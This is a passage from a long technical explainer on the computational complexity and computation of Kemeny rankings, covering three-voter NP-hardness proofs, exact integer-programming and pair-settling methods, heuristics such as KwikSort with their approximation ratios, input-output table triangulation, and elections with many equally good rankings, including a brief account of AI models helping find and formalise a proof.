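| 2 | B, D, F, A, C, E |
| 3 | C, D, E, A, B, F |

Every pair splits 2 to 1. The majorities follow alphabetical order except that D beats A, E beats B and F beats C. Of the 720 possible rankings, only two, ABCDEF and DAEBFC, reverse just three majorities. No ranking can reverse fewer, because every ranking must reverse at least one majority in each of three cycles that share no pair: D beats A beats B beats D, E beats B beats C beats E, and F beats C beats D beats F.

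Peters then replaces each of the six alternatives with a block of M alternatives, where M is very large, and makes one such group of six blocks for every vertex. The majorities put the groups in the order of their vertices' numbers. Putting two blocks in the wrong order adds M² to the ranking's penalty, which is more than everything else in the construction can subtract. A best ranking therefore keeps the groups in order and arranges each in one of its two low-penalty orders, called left and right. This divides the vertices into two sides, and so far every division gives the same penalty.

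The edges make the difference. For each edge, Peters adds two single alternatives, ℓ and r. A best ranking places each of them inside the group of one of the edge's two endpoints. The cost of ℓ against all the other groups is the same at either endpoint, and so is the cost of r. Only the cost within the chosen group varies:

| Extra alternative | In a left group | In a right group |
|---|---|---|
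| ℓ | 0 | M |
| r | 2M | M |

At the endpoint with the lower number, for instance, ℓ loses to block A and beats the other five blocks. In the left order A comes first, so placing ℓ directly below it contradicts none of these results. In the right order D comes before A, so every position for ℓ contradicts its result against at least one of the two.

If the edge is cut, ℓ goes into the left group and r into the right group, for a total of M. If both endpoints are on the left, the total is 0 + 2M, and if both are on the right, it is M + M. A cut edge therefore contributes M less than an uncut one. The majorities among the extra alternatives add less than M altogether. The ranking with the lowest total therefore cuts as many edges as possible, so a fast method for three ballots would solve maximum cut.

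Three voters can produce this tournament. Voters 1 and 3 list the groups from first to last, and voter 2 lists them from last to first. For an edge between vertices i and j, where i < j, voter 1 puts ℓ and r in group i, voter 3 puts them in group j, and voter 2 puts them in the group halfway between. Voter 2 then ranks ℓ and r above all of group i, and voter 3 ranks them below it. These two votes cancel, so voter 1 alone determines how the majority orders ℓ and r relative to the blocks of group i. Similarly, the votes of voters 1 and 2 cancel for group j, so voter 3 determines the order there.

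Every margin in the finished tournament is 1, so the Kemeny and Slater rankings coincide and the proof covers both rules.

Madarasi also reduces from maximum cut and gives each vertex six blocks with two best orders, but counts the cut edges differently. Every vertex in Madarasi's graphs has four edges, so if X is the set of vertices on one side of the cut, the number of cut edges is four times the size of X minus twice the number of edges inside X. Making one block slightly larger lowers the cost by 2M for each vertex in X, and a single extra alternative per edge adds M to the cost if both endpoints are in X. The total saving is therefore M/2 for each cut edge, apart from small errors.

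### How the reduction was found

GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model run with many subagents, found the reduction that Peters published. Peters had been asking language models about the five-voter case for some time, with little success. The prompt that worked included the papers by Conitzer and by Bachmeier and others, and a warning not to try to produce Conitzer's tournaments with five ballots, as earlier attempts had. The model worked on its own for about 6 hours and 45 minutes and produced a proof for five voters. The proof was complicated, with 26 alternatives per vertex instead of six and extra "wall" gadgets to keep the ranking in order.

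Peters simplified this proof over many rounds with GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then asked Claude to work towards a proof for three voters. Claude made little progress but left notes and scripts. Given those and the five-voter proof, GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the three-voter reduction in about four hours.

Peters says he made his main mathematical contribution in the second round of simplification that followed. He suggested, among other things, numbering the vertices so that the two numbers on every edge differ by at least six and have an even sum, which allowed smaller groups and fewer cases. A SAT solver, a program that searches for ways to satisfy a list of logical conditions, helped design the six-alternative election. Peters wrote the paper himself because he considers current models very bad at explaining their thinking to humans.

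With help from Claude models, he also formalised the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so readers can be confident in the theorem without trusting the model that found it or checking the proof by hand. Madarasi's separate proof confirms the result.

### Who wins, and is this ranking the best?

The NP-complete problem is to decide whether some ranking has a total disagreement with the votes of at most b. Voters are more likely to ask whether a particular candidate wins, meaning that some Kemeny ranking puts that candidate first. Finding a ranking with the candidate first doesn't prove this, because a ranking with another candidate first may have less disagreement.

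We could decide whether a candidate is a Kemeny winner with a large batch of NP questions. For every possible score b, we ask whether any ranking has a Kemeny score of at most b, and whether any ranking with the candidate on top does. The candidate wins if both answers first become yes at the same b. The class Theta-2-p contains the problems we can solve quickly given the answers to one such batch, with all the questions fixed in advance. Hemaspaandra, Spakowski and Vogel proved in 2005 that the Kemeny winner problem is complete for this class, so it is as hard as any problem in it. Lampis showed in 2022 that the problem is already this hard with seven voters. Peters thought three would probably be enough, and Madarasi proved it. The same holds for asking whether one candidate is above another in some Kemeny ranking, or in all of them.

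Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra proved in *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* that checking whether a given ranking is optimal is coNP-complete. Problems in coNP, the counterpart of NP, have short proofs for no answers but not necessarily for yes answers. Here, a single better ranking proves that the given one is not optimal, but no known kind of short proof can always confirm that a ranking is optimal. Madarasi shows that the problem remains coNP-complete with three voters, even if the vote on every pair splits 2 to 1.

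Extra requirements can make the problem hard even with two ballots. *Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints* (2026) studies rankings whose top places must meet a condition, such as a cap on the number of alternatives from each group. Finding the best such ranking is NP-hard for any fixed number of voters, two or more. With three voters, it is hard even if each ballot would be an optimal ranking without the condition.

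The three-voter result extends to several related rules, including the squared Kemeny rule and a rule that minimises the distance between the chosen ranking and the voter furthest from it. Earlier proofs for these rules started from four-voter Kemeny problems, and Peters notes that the same arguments now work from three-voter ones.

### When every majority exceeds two thirds

Madarasi also separates easy cases from hard ones by the size of the majorities. If each pairwise majority includes more than two thirds of the voters, the majority preferences form a ranking, which is the only Kemeny ranking.

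If every pairwise majority contains more than two thirds of the voters, the majority tournament has no cycles. Suppose that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with more than two thirds of q voters. The three majorities then total more than 2q votes. But a ranking can agree with at most two of the three results, so q ballots supply at most 2q such votes. Cycles of three are therefore impossible, and a tournament without cycles of three has no cycles of any length.

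Finding the best ranking is easy if every pairwise majority exceeds two thirds of the voters, but guaranteeing anything less doesn't help. With 100 voters, the problem is easy if every majority has at least 67 votes and NP-hard if every majority has exactly 66. When three voters split 2 to 1 on every pair, each majority is exactly two thirds, so the problem is hard. With four voters, the problem is easy if every majority has at least three votes, but hard if some pairs are tied and the rest have majorities of three.

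When majorities fall below the line, their size alone cannot guarantee that the Kemeny ranking is easy to find. However, many elections with much smaller majorities have no cycle, and their Kemeny ranking is just as easy to find.

### Three classes and the cyclic part

Zwicker uses the (j,k)-Kemeny rules described earlier to study what makes the problem hard. In these rules, each ballot sorts the alternatives into j tied classes, and the result sorts them into k classes so that the total margin is as large as possible. Zwicker proves that finding the result is fast if j or k is two, and NP-hard if both are at least three. This explains why plurality, approval voting and Borda's rule are easy to compute although they maximise the same objective as Kemeny's rule.

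The results for different tables of margins point to the cyclic part, the part that differences between scores cannot reproduce:

| Table of margins | Result with two classes | Result with three or more classes |
|---|---|---|
| No cyclic part | fast | fast |
| Only a cyclic part | fast | NP-hard |
| Both parts, but no majority cycle | fast | NP-hard |

If the comparisons have no cyclic part, we can list the alternatives by Borda score and then only need to choose where to divide the list. There are at most (m − 1)^(k − 1) ways to divide m alternatives into k classes like this. The same method works whenever there are two classes, because the cyclic part then doesn't affect the score of any ranking.

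Cycles start to matter once there are three classes. Zwicker's proof uses a three-sided version of maximum cut. For each edge between vertices a and b, it adds two alternatives, d and e, and a loop in which a beats d, d beats b, b beats e and e beats a, all by the same margin. If a and b are in the same class, the loop adds nothing to the total, wherever we put d and e. If they are in different classes, we can place d and e so that two of these wins agree with the ranking and one contradicts it, a net gain of one margin. For example, if a is in the top class and b in the bottom one, we put d in the middle and e at the bottom. The best ranking therefore separates the endpoints of as many edges as possible.

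The last row of the table is more surprising because the majorities there already form a ranking. Zwicker represents each vertex by a chain of four alternatives. The first beats the second by C, the second beats the third by 2C, and the third beats the fourth by C. Two ways of sorting the chain into three classes tie for best, each with a total of 3C. One groups the first two alternatives, and the other groups the last two. As in Peters's proof, two equally good arrangements represent the two sides of a cut.

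The original Kemeny rule is easy to compute on such a table because a full ranking can follow every majority. A result with three classes must leave some pairs tied, and choosing which margins to give up is hard. Zwicker's proof therefore doesn't show that the original rule is hard to compute, but his conclusion still applies to that rule in one direction. When the table has no cyclic part, Kemeny's rule agrees with Borda's and is easy to compute.

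Finding the best ranking can be hard only if there is a cyclic part, but having one doesn't always make it hard. An earlier section showed that sixty voters with identical ballots produce a large cyclic part, yet their Kemeny ranking is obvious. Zwicker suspects, with low confidence, that the three-class problem becomes easy if the cyclic part is only one or two simple loops.

### Does hardness disqualify a rule?

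Bartholdi and colleagues showed that, under a voting rule suggested by Lewis Carroll, finding out whether a given candidate has won is NP-hard. They considered NP-hardness a serious defect in a voting rule and called this one impractical because of it. Georgia Tech's *Voting and social choice* describes the resulting paradox that a candidate's term may expire before anyone can establish who won the election.

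They also proposed "impracticality theorems", according to which any fair rule needs excessive computation in the worst case. Whether this is true depends on what counts as fair. Young and Levenglick proved that only Kemeny's rule satisfies neutrality, reinforcement for rankings and their Condorcet condition, so anyone who requires all three must accept a rule that is hard to compute. The Schulze method and minimax are quick to compute and always elect a Condorcet winner when one exists, but they lack reinforcement. The hardness result is therefore better read as applying to rules that combine these three properties than to voting in general.

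NP-hardness describes the worst cases, which may be rare. The cases in the proofs are unlike real elections. Peters chose a block size that keeps the argument simple, but it turns a graph with ten vertices into an election with about five trillion alternatives. Madarasi's smaller blocks reduce this to about 461,000 if every vertex has four edges. An election with five candidates has only 120 possible rankings, and most political elections have a Condorcet winner. Kemeny's rule always puts that candidate first, so finding the winner requires no search over rankings.

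In *Experiments with Kemeny Ranking*, Ali and Meila compared 104 algorithms and combinations of algorithms. They found that problems in practice fall into three groups, with strong, weak or no consensus among the voters. They recommend different methods for each group and offer a fast test to tell the groups apart. Although finding the best ranking is NP-hard in general, the difficulty of a particular problem therefore depends largely on how much the voters agree.

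The reply is less convincing when a few sources rank many alternatives and disagree strongly. The three-voter theorem shows that the problem can be hard even with few ballots, and rankings of cities by different measures of quality of life often have no Condorcet winner. One could accept a nearly optimal ranking, but Conitzer points out that this effectively changes the voting rule. The change hardly matters for search results, but in an election, a candidate who lost under the approximate ranking could fairly ask whether the exact one would have given a different winner.

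Hardness can also be an advantage when it makes strategic voting difficult. *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) presents a rule whose winner is easy to compute, but under which working out how to vote strategically is NP-complete, even for a voter who knows everyone else's preferences. Like the hardness of Kemeny's rule, this is a worst-case result, so anyone who dismisses the hardness of Kemeny's rule because hard cases may be rare should be equally doubtful that hardness will stop strategic voters.

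## How optimal and near-optimal rankings are computed

Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, but a laptop can often find one in seconds for real ballots with hundreds of alternatives, and prove that no ranking is better. For tables that are too hard for exact methods, faster methods find good rankings, and some of them guarantee a limit on how far the result can be from the best one.

### One yes-or-no variable for every pair

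The standard exact method is an integer programme, which minimises a sum under linear constraints using whole-number variables. The variable x_ij is 1 if the ranking places i above j and 0 if it places j above i. Since x_ji = 1 − x_ij, each pair needs only one variable.

Among Condorcet's 60 voters, placing a above b overrules 27 votes and placing b above a overrules 33. The pair therefore costs 27x_ab + 33(1 − x_ab), or 33 − 6x_ab. Adding the other two pairs in the same way gives the whole problem:

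minimise 110 − 6x_ab − 24x_bc − 10x_ca

subject to 1 ≤ x_ab + x_bc + x_ca ≤ 2, with each variable 0 or 1.

The constraint excludes the two cycles, whose sums are 3 and 0, and leaves the six rankings. The minimum has x_ab = 0 and x_bc = x_ca = 1. This is the ranking b, c, a, which overrules 76 votes.

With more alternatives, every set of three needs this double constraint. Excluding every loop of three also excludes all longer loops, so they need no constraints of their own. A problem with 100 alternatives has 4,950 variables and 323,400 constraints, and one with 1,000 has 499,500 variables and about 332 million constraints.

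If the variables may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes a linear programme, which is much easier to solve. Its minimum is never higher than that of the original problem, so it provides a lower bound. If the solution consists of whole numbers, it describes a best ranking. Such a solution always exists for five alternatives or fewer, but for six or more, every optimal solution may contain fractions, which do not describe a ranking.

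### Ruling out rankings without examining them

The solver uses branch and bound to eliminate the fractions. It picks a pair i and j and creates two smaller problems, one with i above j and one with j above i. It computes a lower bound for each and drops any problem whose bound is no better than the value of the best ranking found so far.

The same idea works by hand if we choose the top alternative first. In the earlier example with 24 voters, x beats y by 10, y beats p and q by 8 each, p and q beat x by 6 each, and p beats q by 2. Each choice of a first place immediately reverses some of these margins:

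| First place | Margins reversed | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| y | 10 | The other three form no cycle, so y, p, q, x costs 10 in total |
| x | 12 | Drop, since 12 is more than 10 |
| q | 10 | Drop, since no ranking here can cost less than 10 |
| p | 8 | Try second places: x makes 14, q makes 16 and y makes 18, so drop all three |

This proves that y, p, q, x is a best ranking after completing only one of the 24 possible rankings.

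Commercial solvers also add cuts, which are constraints that every ranking satisfies but the current fractional solution violates. Even so, Phung and Hamel (2025), in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules*, report that running times become unreasonable and very erratic from about 100 alternatives. They therefore shrink the problem before passing it to the solver.

### Settling pairs in advance

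One way to shrink the problem is to use the extended Condorcet criterion. If every alternative in a group beats every alternative outside it, the group comes first in every Kemeny ranking, so we can rank the group and the rest separately. If 100 alternatives split this way into ten groups of ten, we have ten problems with about 3.6 million possible rankings each, instead of one problem with 100! rankings.

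Finding the groups is quick. Members of a higher group always have more majority wins than members of a lower one, so we sort the alternatives from most wins to fewest and cut the list wherever every alternative above the cut beats every alternative below it. If the alternative at the bottom of the list beats the one at the top, that single result rules out every cut.

Phung and Hamel therefore also settle the order of individual pairs. Suppose x beats y, but a ranking places y above x with a set Z of other alternatives between them. We could move y down to just below x, or x up to just above y. Both moves gain the margin of x over y. The first loses the margins of y over the members of Z, and the second loses their margins over x. If some weighted average of the two net gains is positive, at least one of the moves improves the ranking, so the original was not a Kemeny ranking.

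We don't know which alternatives are in Z, so the rule assumes the worst and counts only those that speak against the move. Every Kemeny ranking places x above y if, for some α between 0 and 1,

margin of x over y > sum over z of max(0, α × margin of y over z + (1 − α) × margin of z over x).

The sum can omit any z that earlier steps have placed above y or below x, because z cannot then lie between x and y. Each settled pair can therefore help settle others.

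The special case α = ½ is a rule that Milosz and Hamel published in 2020. For the 24 voters, it settles only that p is above q. The margin of y over p is 8, so placing y above p requires a sum below 8, but x contributes (6 + 10)/2 = 8. With α = 0.8, x contributes 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8 and q contributes 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0, so the new rule places y above p. It also places y above q. Only the position of x is then open, which leaves four of the 24 possible rankings.

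Two extensions settle more pairs. The first accepts pairs for which the two sides of the condition are equal. The order of each such pair holds in some Kemeny ranking, but these orders may not all hold in the same one, so Phung and Hamel keep only a subset they prove compatible. The second applies to pairs that can have only a few alternatives between them, and solves the small problems these alternatives form.

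### How agreement affects the running time

Phung and Hamel tested the rules on random elections with 500 alternatives and ten voters. They generated the votes with the Mallows model, in which voters make errors about a true ranking. Each row of the table shows averages over 100 elections. The first column gives the probability that a voter correctly orders two alternatives that are adjacent in the true ranking.

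| Neighbours ordered correctly | Pairs settled | Largest group by splitting alone | Largest group after settling pairs | Time to settle pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 99.8% | 27 | 11 | 0.5 s |
| 56% | 99.7% | 58 | 17 | 0.9 s |
| 54% | 99.6% | 206 | 30 | 2.3 s |
| 53% | 98.9% | 484 | 100 | 7.0 s |
| 51% | 95.0% | 500 | 496 | 2.1 s |

In this model, voters who order neighbouring alternatives correctly only 54% of the time still agree on most pairs, because they rarely confuse alternatives that are far apart. At 51%, about 6,300 of the 124,750 pairs remain unresolved, and they are spread so widely that the problem can hardly be split into smaller ones.

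Ties also make splitting harder, because a group must strictly beat every alternative below it. In elections with 100 alternatives, an even number of voters and 53% accuracy, the largest group had 80 to 100 members after splitting alone and 20 to 50 after pairs were also settled. Of 2,400 random elections with 100 alternatives, only four could not be solved within five minutes, and each of those had five voters whose opinions were almost random.

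Real rankings were easier to solve than the hardest random ones. The tests used more than 5,300 elections from the PrefLib database that had at least 20 alternatives and that splitting alone did not solve. Only four exceeded a limit of 300 seconds on a MacBook Air. The largest election in the set had about a thousand alternatives, though the average in the top size class was 356. In that class, the 569 elections with the least agreement took about 3.5 seconds each, including the time to settle pairs.

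On 199 elections with 161 to 700 alternatives and little agreement, the new method averaged about 2 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for splitting followed by a commercial solver. On the easiest small elections, it took about four times as long as the solver, but both took less than 0.02 seconds.

### Putting an economy in order

The best-known use of the linear ordering problem is triangulating input–output tables in economics, which involves no voters. Wassily Leontief won the 1973 Nobel Prize in economics for his analysis of these tables. Each table has a row and a column for every industry, and the entry in row i, column j is the value of the inputs that industry j buys from industry i. Triangulation reorders the industries so that as much of this value as possible lies above the diagonal. Suppliers then tend to come before their customers, and the entries below the diagonal are sales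 from later industries to earlier ones.

In this invented example, each row sells to each column:

| | Power | Steel | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Power** | – | 30 | 20 |
| **Steel** | 5 | – | 50 |
| **Machinery** | 15 | 12 | – |

The order shown is the best one, with 100 of the 132 units above the diagonal. Machinery still supplies the two industries ranked above it, so the industries do not form a simple chain.

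Researchers have long tested their methods on LOLIB, a library of matrices compiled in 2010 and later extended. Fagiolo, Baioletti and Santucci (2026), in *Linear Ordering Problem*, list how many of its problems have a proven optimum, using a count from 2022:

| Set | Contents | Rows | Problems | Proven optima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IO | real input–output tables, 1959–1979 | 44–79 | 50 | 50 |
| SGB | random, very uneven entries | 75 | 25 | 25 |
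| MB | random, some entries set to zero | 100–250 | 30 | 30 |
| Spec | mixed, including tennis results | 11–452 | 37 | 30 |
| RandB | random | 40–50 | 90 | 71 |
| RandA1 | random | 100–500 | 100 | 0 |
| RandA2 | counts from random rankings | 100–200 | 75 | 0 |
| xLOLIB | enlarged IO tables | 150–250 | 78 | 0 |
| xLOLIB2 | enlarged IO tables | 300–1,000 | 200 | 0 |

Of the 685 problems, 206 have a proven optimum, including all those from real economies. Difficulty depends on more than size, since all the MB matrices are solved, including some with 250 rows, while 19 RandB matrices with at most 50 rows are not. Fagiolo and colleagues attribute the difference to the zeros in MB and to the spread of the entries, since a few very large flows can decide much of the order. In the real tables, the standard deviation is typically 3.7 times the mean, compared with 0.6 times in RandB.

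The enlarged tables are less realistic than their name suggests. Each is a larger matrix filled with entries drawn at random from a real one, which keeps the mixture of large and small flows but destroys the links between particular industries.

Fagiolo and colleagues built a new benchmark from EXIOBASE, a database of trade between 49 regions in 200 products. Its entries measure how much of one product goes into each euro's worth of another, so a product doesn't dominate the table merely because its industry is large. The benchmark has four sets:

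- 49 regional economies in 2022, with 89 to 176 products each once products without any flows are removed
- 28 yearly tables of trade between the regions, from 1995 to 2022
- 49 tables with only ten broad sectors, small enough to check all 3.6 million rankings
- 49 artificial tables with 300 rows, enlarged in the same way as xLOLIB

The first set contributes most, because its tables describe real economies and are two to three times as large as those in LOLIB. For the three sets with larger tables, the benchmark records only the best values found by heuristics, without proof of optimality.

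### Good rankings without a proof

A heuristic looks for a good ranking without guaranteeing that it is the best. Becker's method divides the total votes for each alternative by the total votes against it, ranks the alternative with the highest ratio first, removes it and recalculates the ratios for the rest. For Condorcet's 60 voters, the ratios are 58/62 for a, 69/51 for b and 53/67 for c, so b comes first. Of the other two, c beats a by 35 to 25. The resulting order of b, c, a is the Kemeny ranking, whereas sorting once by Borda score gives b, a, c.

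The recursive Borda method puts every alternative with more wins than losses in an upper group and the others in a lower one, then recalculates the scores within each group. It also finds the ranking b, c, a here. *Decomposition-Based Constructive Heuristics for the Linear Ordering Problem* compared it on xLOLIB with Becker's method, the ordinary Borda order and two other ways of dividing the alternatives. One ignores small margins until the majority graph splits into groups. The other divides the alternatives into two groups so that as little weight as possible points from the lower group to the upper. Recursive Borda gave the best rankings on average.

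Its advantage shrank once the researchers improved all the rankings by local search. Local search takes one alternative out of the ranking, puts it back in a better place, and repeats until no such move helps. For the 24 voters, a search that starts from x, y, p, q reaches the Kemeny ranking in one step by moving x to the end. In larger problems, the search can stop at a ranking that no single move improves, although a better one exists.

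The leading heuristics differ in how they escape from such rankings. CD-RVNS partly dismantles the ranking and rebuilds it before searching again. MA-EDM keeps a whole population of good rankings and makes sure that they stay different from one another. Fagiolo and colleagues ran each 30 times on every larger EXIOBASE table:

| Tables | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 28 tables of trade between regions | no significant difference |
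| 49 regional economies | CD-RVNS significantly better on 29, MA-EDM on 4 |
| 49 artificial tables with 300 rows | MA-EDM significantly better on 46 |

On the trade tables, both methods reached essentially the same value in every run. This suggests that they found the optimum, but both heuristics could have missed the same better ranking. On the other instances, we can tell which method came closer to the best value found, but we don't know how far that value is from the true optimum.

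### KwikSort

KwikSort, by Ailon, Charikar and Newman, is very simple and does have a guarantee. It picks one alternative at random as a pivot, puts those that beat the pivot above it and those that lose to it below it, then treats the two groups in the same way. For the 24 voters, the first pivot determines the result:

| First pivot | Ranking | Reversed margins | Votes overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
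| x | p, q, x, y | 16 | 68 |
| y | x, y, p, q | 12 | 64 |
| p | y, p, q, x | 10 | 62 |
| q | y, p, q, x | 10 | 62 |

The average is 64 overruled votes, compared with 62 for the Kemeny ranking.

The guarantee is easiest to prove when each pair has a single result, as in a round-robin competition without draws. KwikSort never reverses a result that involves the current pivot. It can reverse a's win over b only if the pivot is a third player, c, and the three form a cycle in which b beats c and c beats a.

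For each cycle of three, let s be the probability that one of its members becomes the pivot while all three are still in the same group. When this happens, KwikSort reverses exactly one of the cycle's three results, each with the same probability. The expected number of reversals is therefore the sum of s over all cycles. Each result in a cycle has probability s/3 of being reversed because of that cycle. Since a result can be reversed only once, the values of s/3 for all the cycles that contain it add up to at most 1.

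The best ranking must also reverse at least one result in every cycle. If we give each cycle a weight of s/3, the cycles broken by any one reversal have weights that add up to at most 1. The best ranking therefore needs at least as many reversals as the sum of the weights, which is a third of KwikSort's expected number. So on average, KwikSort makes at most three times as many reversals as necessary.

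### What the ratios guarantee

When each pair has vote shares instead of a single result, KwikSort's approximation ratio rises to 5. It falls to 2 if the shares come from complete rankings, because a voter who prefers a to c must also prefer a to b or b to c, which limits how badly the pairs among any three items can conflict.

Picking one voter's ballot at random is even simpler and also has a ratio of 2 for complete rankings. If a share w of the voters prefer i to j, the random ballot is expected to overrule a share 2w(1 − w) of the voters on that pair. Every ranking must overrule at least the smaller of w and 1 − w, and 2w(1 − w) is at most twice that. For Condorcet's 60 voters, a random ballot overrules 84 votes on average, and the best ranking overrules 76. Taking the better of KwikSort's ranking and a random ballot lowers the ratio to 11/7, or about 1.57.

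Ostovari and Zarei (2026), in *Improved Combinatorial Approximation for Feedback Arc Set and Rank Aggregation*, improve KwikSort by making the comparison with the pivot random too. An alternative goes above the pivot with a probability equal to its share of the votes. This gives an approximation ratio of 3 for any vote shares, compared with 4 for the best earlier method of similar speed. For complete rankings, they always follow a majority of two thirds or more, and follow a smaller majority with a probability that rises with its size (0.8 for a 60% majority), which gives a ratio of 5/3. They also conjecture that combining this method with a random ballot gives 1.45, which they checked by computer on a fine grid of cases but did not prove.

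Familiar voting rules also have guarantees. Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra proved that sorting by total wins, which is Borda's order, has a ratio of 5, and found tournaments on which its ratio comes arbitrarily close to 5. Phung and Hamel (2026) give ratios for Copeland's rule in *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem*. Solving the linear programme and turning its fractions into a ranking gives better ratios but takes much longer. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy (2007), in *How to Rank with Few Errors*, cite a ratio of 4/3 for complete rankings from earlier work by the inventors of KwikSort.

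| Method | Any vote shares | Complete rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland's order | 9 | 4 |
| Borda's order | 5 | 5 |
| KwikSort | 5 | 2 |
| Random ballot | – | 2 |
| Better of KwikSort and random ballot | – | 11/7 |
| Ostovari and Zarei's method | 3 | 5/3 |
| Linear programme | 2.127 | 4/3 |

These ratios can be weaker guarantees than they seem because they count all overruled votes, including the minorities that every ranking must overrule. For Condorcet's voters, the worst ranking overrules 104 votes, only 1.37 times the minimum. Every ranking therefore meets a guarantee of 5/3 or 11/7, and even a ratio of 4/3 excludes only the worst one. A ratio is most informative in elections where voters largely agree and the best ranking overrules few votes, but exact methods solve those elections easily.

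### Arbitrarily close, if no pair is missing

In theory, we can get as close to the best ranking as we like. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy proved that, for any λ above zero, a randomised polynomial-time algorithm finds a ranking whose expected cost is less than 1 + λ times the minimum. Such a family of algorithms is a polynomial-time approximation scheme. It works as follows:

1. Start from a reasonable ranking, such as the order by total wins.
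2. Move single alternatives until no move helps.
3. Split the list at a random point in its middle third, and continue splitting both parts until only single alternatives remain.
4. For each part, also compute a ranking by a sampling method whose error is at most a tiny fraction of the square of the part's size. Keep this ranking if it is better than joining the two smaller parts.

The first two steps are almost half a century older than the theorem, because Slater and Alway used them as a heuristic in 1961.

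If even the best ranking contradicts many comparisons, the sampling error is small relative to that number. If it contradicts few, the ranking from step 2 is already close to it, so few alternatives end up on the wrong side of a split. Even a misplaced alternative that belongs at the very top adds few contradictions. Moving it up would not improve the ranking from step 2, and moving it down would not improve the best ranking, so it must win and lose about equally against the alternatives in between.

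The theorem requires the comparisons of each pair to have a total weight of at least a fixed positive number b. If two rankings order a pair differently, every comparison of that pair contradicts one of them, which adds at least b to the total weight the two rankings contradict. Two rankings that each contradict little weight can therefore disagree on only a few pairs, so once we find one such ranking, we know that the best ranking orders most pairs the same way.

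This argument fails when some pairs are never compared. Suppose 100 players form two leagues of 50 that never meet. Placing the first league above the second gives the same objective value as the reverse, although the two rankings disagree on 2,500 pairs. With few comparisons, the sampling error can also exceed the objective value of the best ranking. For graphs with missing pairs, the best guaranteed approximation ratio is of the order of log n × log log n, where n is the number of alternatives. Finding a ranking within a ratio of about 1.36 is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time approximation scheme can exist unless P = NP.

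The scheme is of little practical use because its running time grows with the sixth power of n for a fixed accuracy, and doubly exponentially as λ shrinks. Someone who wants a ranking within 1% of the best would do better with the exact methods or a good heuristic.

### Easy tournaments, worst cases and fixed pairs

Some tournaments can be ranked optimally in polynomial time whatever their margins. *Tournament Ranking* (Song, Yang and Zang, 2026) gives a method for Möbius-free tournaments, which contain none of four small patterns of arrows. In these tournaments, the smallest total margin that a ranking must reverse equals the largest number of cycles we can choose without using any arrow more times than its margin. The cycles prove that a ranking that reverses only this total is optimal, much as three separate cycles proved that Peters's six-alternative election needs three reversals.

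Möbius-free tournaments consist of small blocks arranged in a chain, so the algorithm can work along it. Its time bound grows as n⁹, so doubling the number of alternatives multiplies the bound by 512. The class is also narrow, since a large random tournament almost certainly contains one of the forbidden patterns.

Another approach makes the running time depend on how much the best ranking disagrees with the comparisons. *Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament, Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (2010) gives an algorithm that searches only among rankings close to a good starting one, and it has less to search when that disagreement is low. This is consistent with the experiments in which agreement among voters made problems easy.

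For any table, we can also ask how much a best ranking might have to reverse. Reversing half the total margin is always enough, because if a ranking reverses more than half, the opposite ranking reverses less. Zhou (2026), in *The optimal constant for minimum weight feedback arc sets in oriented graphs*, proves that some ranking reverses at most a share

1/2 − √2/(6√Δ)

of the total margin, where Δ is the largest number of opponents that any alternative has. This holds even when pairs are missing. With 100 opponents the limit is 47.6%, compared with 49.6% under a bound that Alon proved in 2002. A cycle of three equal margins has Δ = 2 and a limit of one third, which is exactly what it needs, so no larger constant than √2/6 can work for every graph.

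A fast algorithm achieves this limit on average. It takes the alternatives in random order and compares the total weight of each one's wins and losses against the alternatives not yet placed. If the wins weigh more, it puts the alternative in the highest free place, and otherwise in the lowest. The final ranking therefore agrees with the heavier of the two at each step.

In some applications, the order of certain pairs is fixed in advance. For example, a biologist might combine old, noisy rankings from laboratory tests after learning that one step in a process must come before another. Phung and Hamel (2026) adapt the rules for settling pairs to this case. The original rules rely on moving x up or y down, but a fixed pair may forbid one of these moves, so the adapted rules use only the moves that are still allowed.

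When the order of some pairs is fixed in advance, an extension of Copeland's rule keeps the original rule's approximation ratios of 4 for elections and 9 for other tables of paired comparisons, but its ranking may violate some of the fixed orders. Two slower methods that first solve a linear programme always respect the fixed orders, with ratios of 4 and 8 for elections. Exact solutions become much harder to compute when the fixed orders contradict every unconstrained Kemeny ranking.

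## When several rankings are equally good or ties are allowed

An exact method can stop once it has proved that no ranking is better than the one it has found. Other rankings may be just as good. If 100 voters split evenly between a and b, and a best ranking places the two next to each other, swapping them gives another best ranking. Cycles can have the same effect, because reversing one majority may cost as much as reversing another. Cameron, Charmot and Pulaj (2021), in *On the Linear Ordering Problem and the Rankability of Data*, show the possibilities with three alternatives:

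| Results | Best rankings | Most pairs on which two of them differ |
|---|---|---|
| a beats b and c, b beats c | 1 | 0 |
| a beats b and c, b and c tie | 2 | 1 |
| a beats b, b beats c, c beats a, all equally | 3 | 2 |
| All three tie | 6 | 3 |

If k adjacent items in a best ranking all tie with one another, all k! ways of ordering them are equally good, so ten such items are enough to give 3.6 million best rankings.

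Muravyov (2013), in *Ordinal measurement, preference aggregation and interlaboratory comparisons*, generated 3,600 random sets of ballots, with 4 to 15 voters and 10, 15 or 20 alternatives, and listed all the Kemeny rankings of each. Most sets had between 2 and 100. Nearly 10% had several hundred, and in about 5% the number approached or passed a million. The largest number was 11,279,826, from four voters who ranked 20 alternatives without ties. Four random ballots split two against two on any given pair with probability 3/8, so on average about 71 of the 190 pairs have no majority. In another case with four voters, 447,614 rankings agreed with every majority. Random ballots are close to the worst case, however, because real voters usually agree to some extent.

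Missing or zero entries also increase the number of best rankings. Fagiolo and colleagues set one more entry to zero at a time in their 49 ten-sector economic tables and checked every ranking at each step. The average number of best rankings grew exponentially with the share of zeros. In the extreme case, an industry that neither buys from nor sells to the others can go anywhere in a best ranking, so adding one to a table of 149 industries multiplies the number of best rankings by 150.

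### Half a million best rankings

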